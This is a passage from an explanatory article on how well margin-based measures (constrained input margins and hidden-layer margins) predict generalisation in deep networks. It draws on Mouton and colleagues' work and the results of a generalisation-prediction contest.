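An automatic rule picks the number of components by finding the bend in the curve of variance explained, without using the class labels. It chose between 3 and 8 components for each dataset, whose images have 784 or 3,072 pixel values. Mouton and colleagues also refine the estimate by moving the image a quarter of the estimated distance, recomputing the gradients, and repeating until the distance settles, while keeping every pixel within its valid range.

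The measures were compared by Kendall's rank correlation between networks' average margins and their test accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on the order of every pair of networks, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Task | Dataset | Constrained input margin | Plain input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, average of all layers |
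|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
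| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

An average of 0.66 means that the constrained margin orders about 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the plain input margin and 75% for the first-hidden-layer margin. Constrained margins outperform both kinds of hidden margin on six of the eight tasks, but do worse than the first-hidden-layer margin on Tasks 4 and 5.

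Some of this lead comes from the step-by-step refinement, which Mouton and colleagues did not apply to hidden margins in that comparison. With the one-step formula for both, constrained input margins average 0.58 and hidden margins 0.51, and on the contest's own score they are almost level, at 17.6 and 16.8. For his doctoral dissertation, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) also computed refined hidden margins, which took about ten days, but they were hardly better than the one-step version (0.53 against 0.51). Constrained input margins therefore do about as well as hidden margins when both are estimated roughly, and better when both are estimated carefully.

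The contest scores also show how well each measure works on tasks its inventors could not tune it on. The table averages the published scores over the four open tasks and the four hidden ones. In the last three rows, the constrained margins use the refined formula and the other margins use the one-step formula.

| Measure | Open tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Natekar and Sharma, clustering × mixup error | 19.9 | 22.9 |
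| Natekar and Sharma, hidden margins of mixup samples | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Plain input margins | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Hidden margins, first layer | 25.2 | 8.3 |
| Constrained input margins | 29.1 | 27.2 |

Hidden margins lose about two thirds of their score on the four hidden tasks, while constrained margins lose almost nothing. Mouton and colleagues did their work after the contest had closed and its data were public, but they say they tuned nothing on those tasks.

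Two further checks support the explanation. When margins were measured along ten consecutive components at a time, the first ten predicted generalisation best and later groups did progressively worse, reaching negative correlations on Task 1. As more components were included, the correlation on Tasks 1 and 4 fell until it matched that of plain input margins. On Task 5 the correlation instead rose with the number of components, though only to 0.4, at 270 components. Nobody has explained why that task is different.

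Constrained margins also cannot be compared directly between shallow and deeper networks. On Task 1, constrained margin is clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differs between the two groups.

These results bear on the first reading of the objection, that pixel distance is the wrong distance. Mouton and colleagues point out that restricting the directions is equivalent to defining a new metric on images. Euclidean distance between pixels does turn out to predict generalisation poorly, as Varga and colleagues feared, but correcting it required only the training images and no hidden layer. The new metric resembles the one mixup applies implicitly, which also weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. However, the tests did not restrict hidden margins to the main directions of the hidden space,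 and doing so might improve their predictions too.

### Which hidden layer to measure

Mouton's dissertation looks more closely at why hidden margins are unreliable. Other researchers had measured margins at the first layer, the last layer, three evenly spaced layers, or all layers, so he tried each.

| Where the margin is measured | Average rank correlation | Task 1 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
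| Input | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Three evenly spaced layers | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

On average, hidden margins predict generalisation better than input margins, whichever hidden layer is chosen. But the last layer is the best choice on Task 1 and nearly useless on Task 5, where it does worse than the input, and there is no known way to tell beforehand which layer will work. The hidden-margin averages in the earlier table are therefore optimistic, because Mouton and colleagues picked the two best choices after seeing the results.

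Hidden margins predict generalisation much better when a regression can be fitted to networks with known test accuracies. Mouton repeated the regression of Jiang and colleagues on the contest networks, fitting it on two thirds of each task's networks and testing it on the rest. With two summary numbers per layer, hidden margins beat input margins on all eight tasks. On Task 6 the R² was 0.72 for hidden margins and −0.13 for input margins. Adding the input margins to the hidden ones changed little on most tasks. A regression can learn how much weight to give each layer for one family of networks, whereas a plain average weights all layers equally. This probably explains why hidden margins looked strong in 2018 but erratic in the contest, where contestants had no test accuracies to fit for the hidden tasks.

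He ruled out the inaccuracy of the one-step formula as an explanation for the failures. The formula's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, especially for images far from the boundary, but replacing them with the refined estimate raised the rank correlation by at most 0.1 on any task, for input and hidden margins alike.

Hidden margins also do not fail consistently for any particular setting. Among networks that differ only in weight decay, first-layer hidden margins ranked every pair correctly on Tasks 6 and 9 but did barely better than chance on Task 7.

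Normalising hidden margins for scale may be part of the problem, as Mouton suspects. In a separate experiment, he trained fully connected networks on MNIST that differed only in width. As the networks grew wider, their input margins grew, but their normalised hidden margins shrank. Without the normalisation, the hidden margins mostly stayed constant beyond a certain width. Distances in spaces of different dimension are hard to compare, but input margins avoid this difficulty because all networks trained on the same images share one input space. When width was the only difference, plain input margins did predict generalisation.

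### Prediction and improvement

A measure can predict test accuracy without causing it. The obvious test is to train networks to have larger margins. This raised accuracy on full, clean datasets for Wei and Ma but not for Elsayed and colleagues. Adversarial training enlarges plain input margins and often lowers ordinary accuracy. Nobody in these studies trained a network to enlarge its constrained margins. Mouton and colleagues think a larger constrained margin may always help, because no network in their plots had both a large one and low accuracy, though this is only a correlation among networks that were already trained.

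The networks are also small by current standards. Those in the contest have at most 12 convolutional layers, no skip connections, and inputs of 32 × 32 pixels or less. Mouton left out larger architectures because of the amount of computation the margins require.

*Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) measures margins in detectors that look for pasted-in regions in photographs, across 20 image domains. Only the margins at the first and last hidden layers correlated clearly with the generalisation gap, so the choice of layer matters there too. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) studies much larger models, including pretrained vision networks on ImageNet and pretrained language models on a sentence-comparison task. In both, test accuracy correlated strongly with the effective dimension of the hidden representations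 and with the distance between the representations of two separate samples of the data. This suggests that the geometry of the latent space is still related to accuracy at that scale. The study did not measure margins, so it does not show whether a hidden margin would predict better than a constrained input margin in such models.
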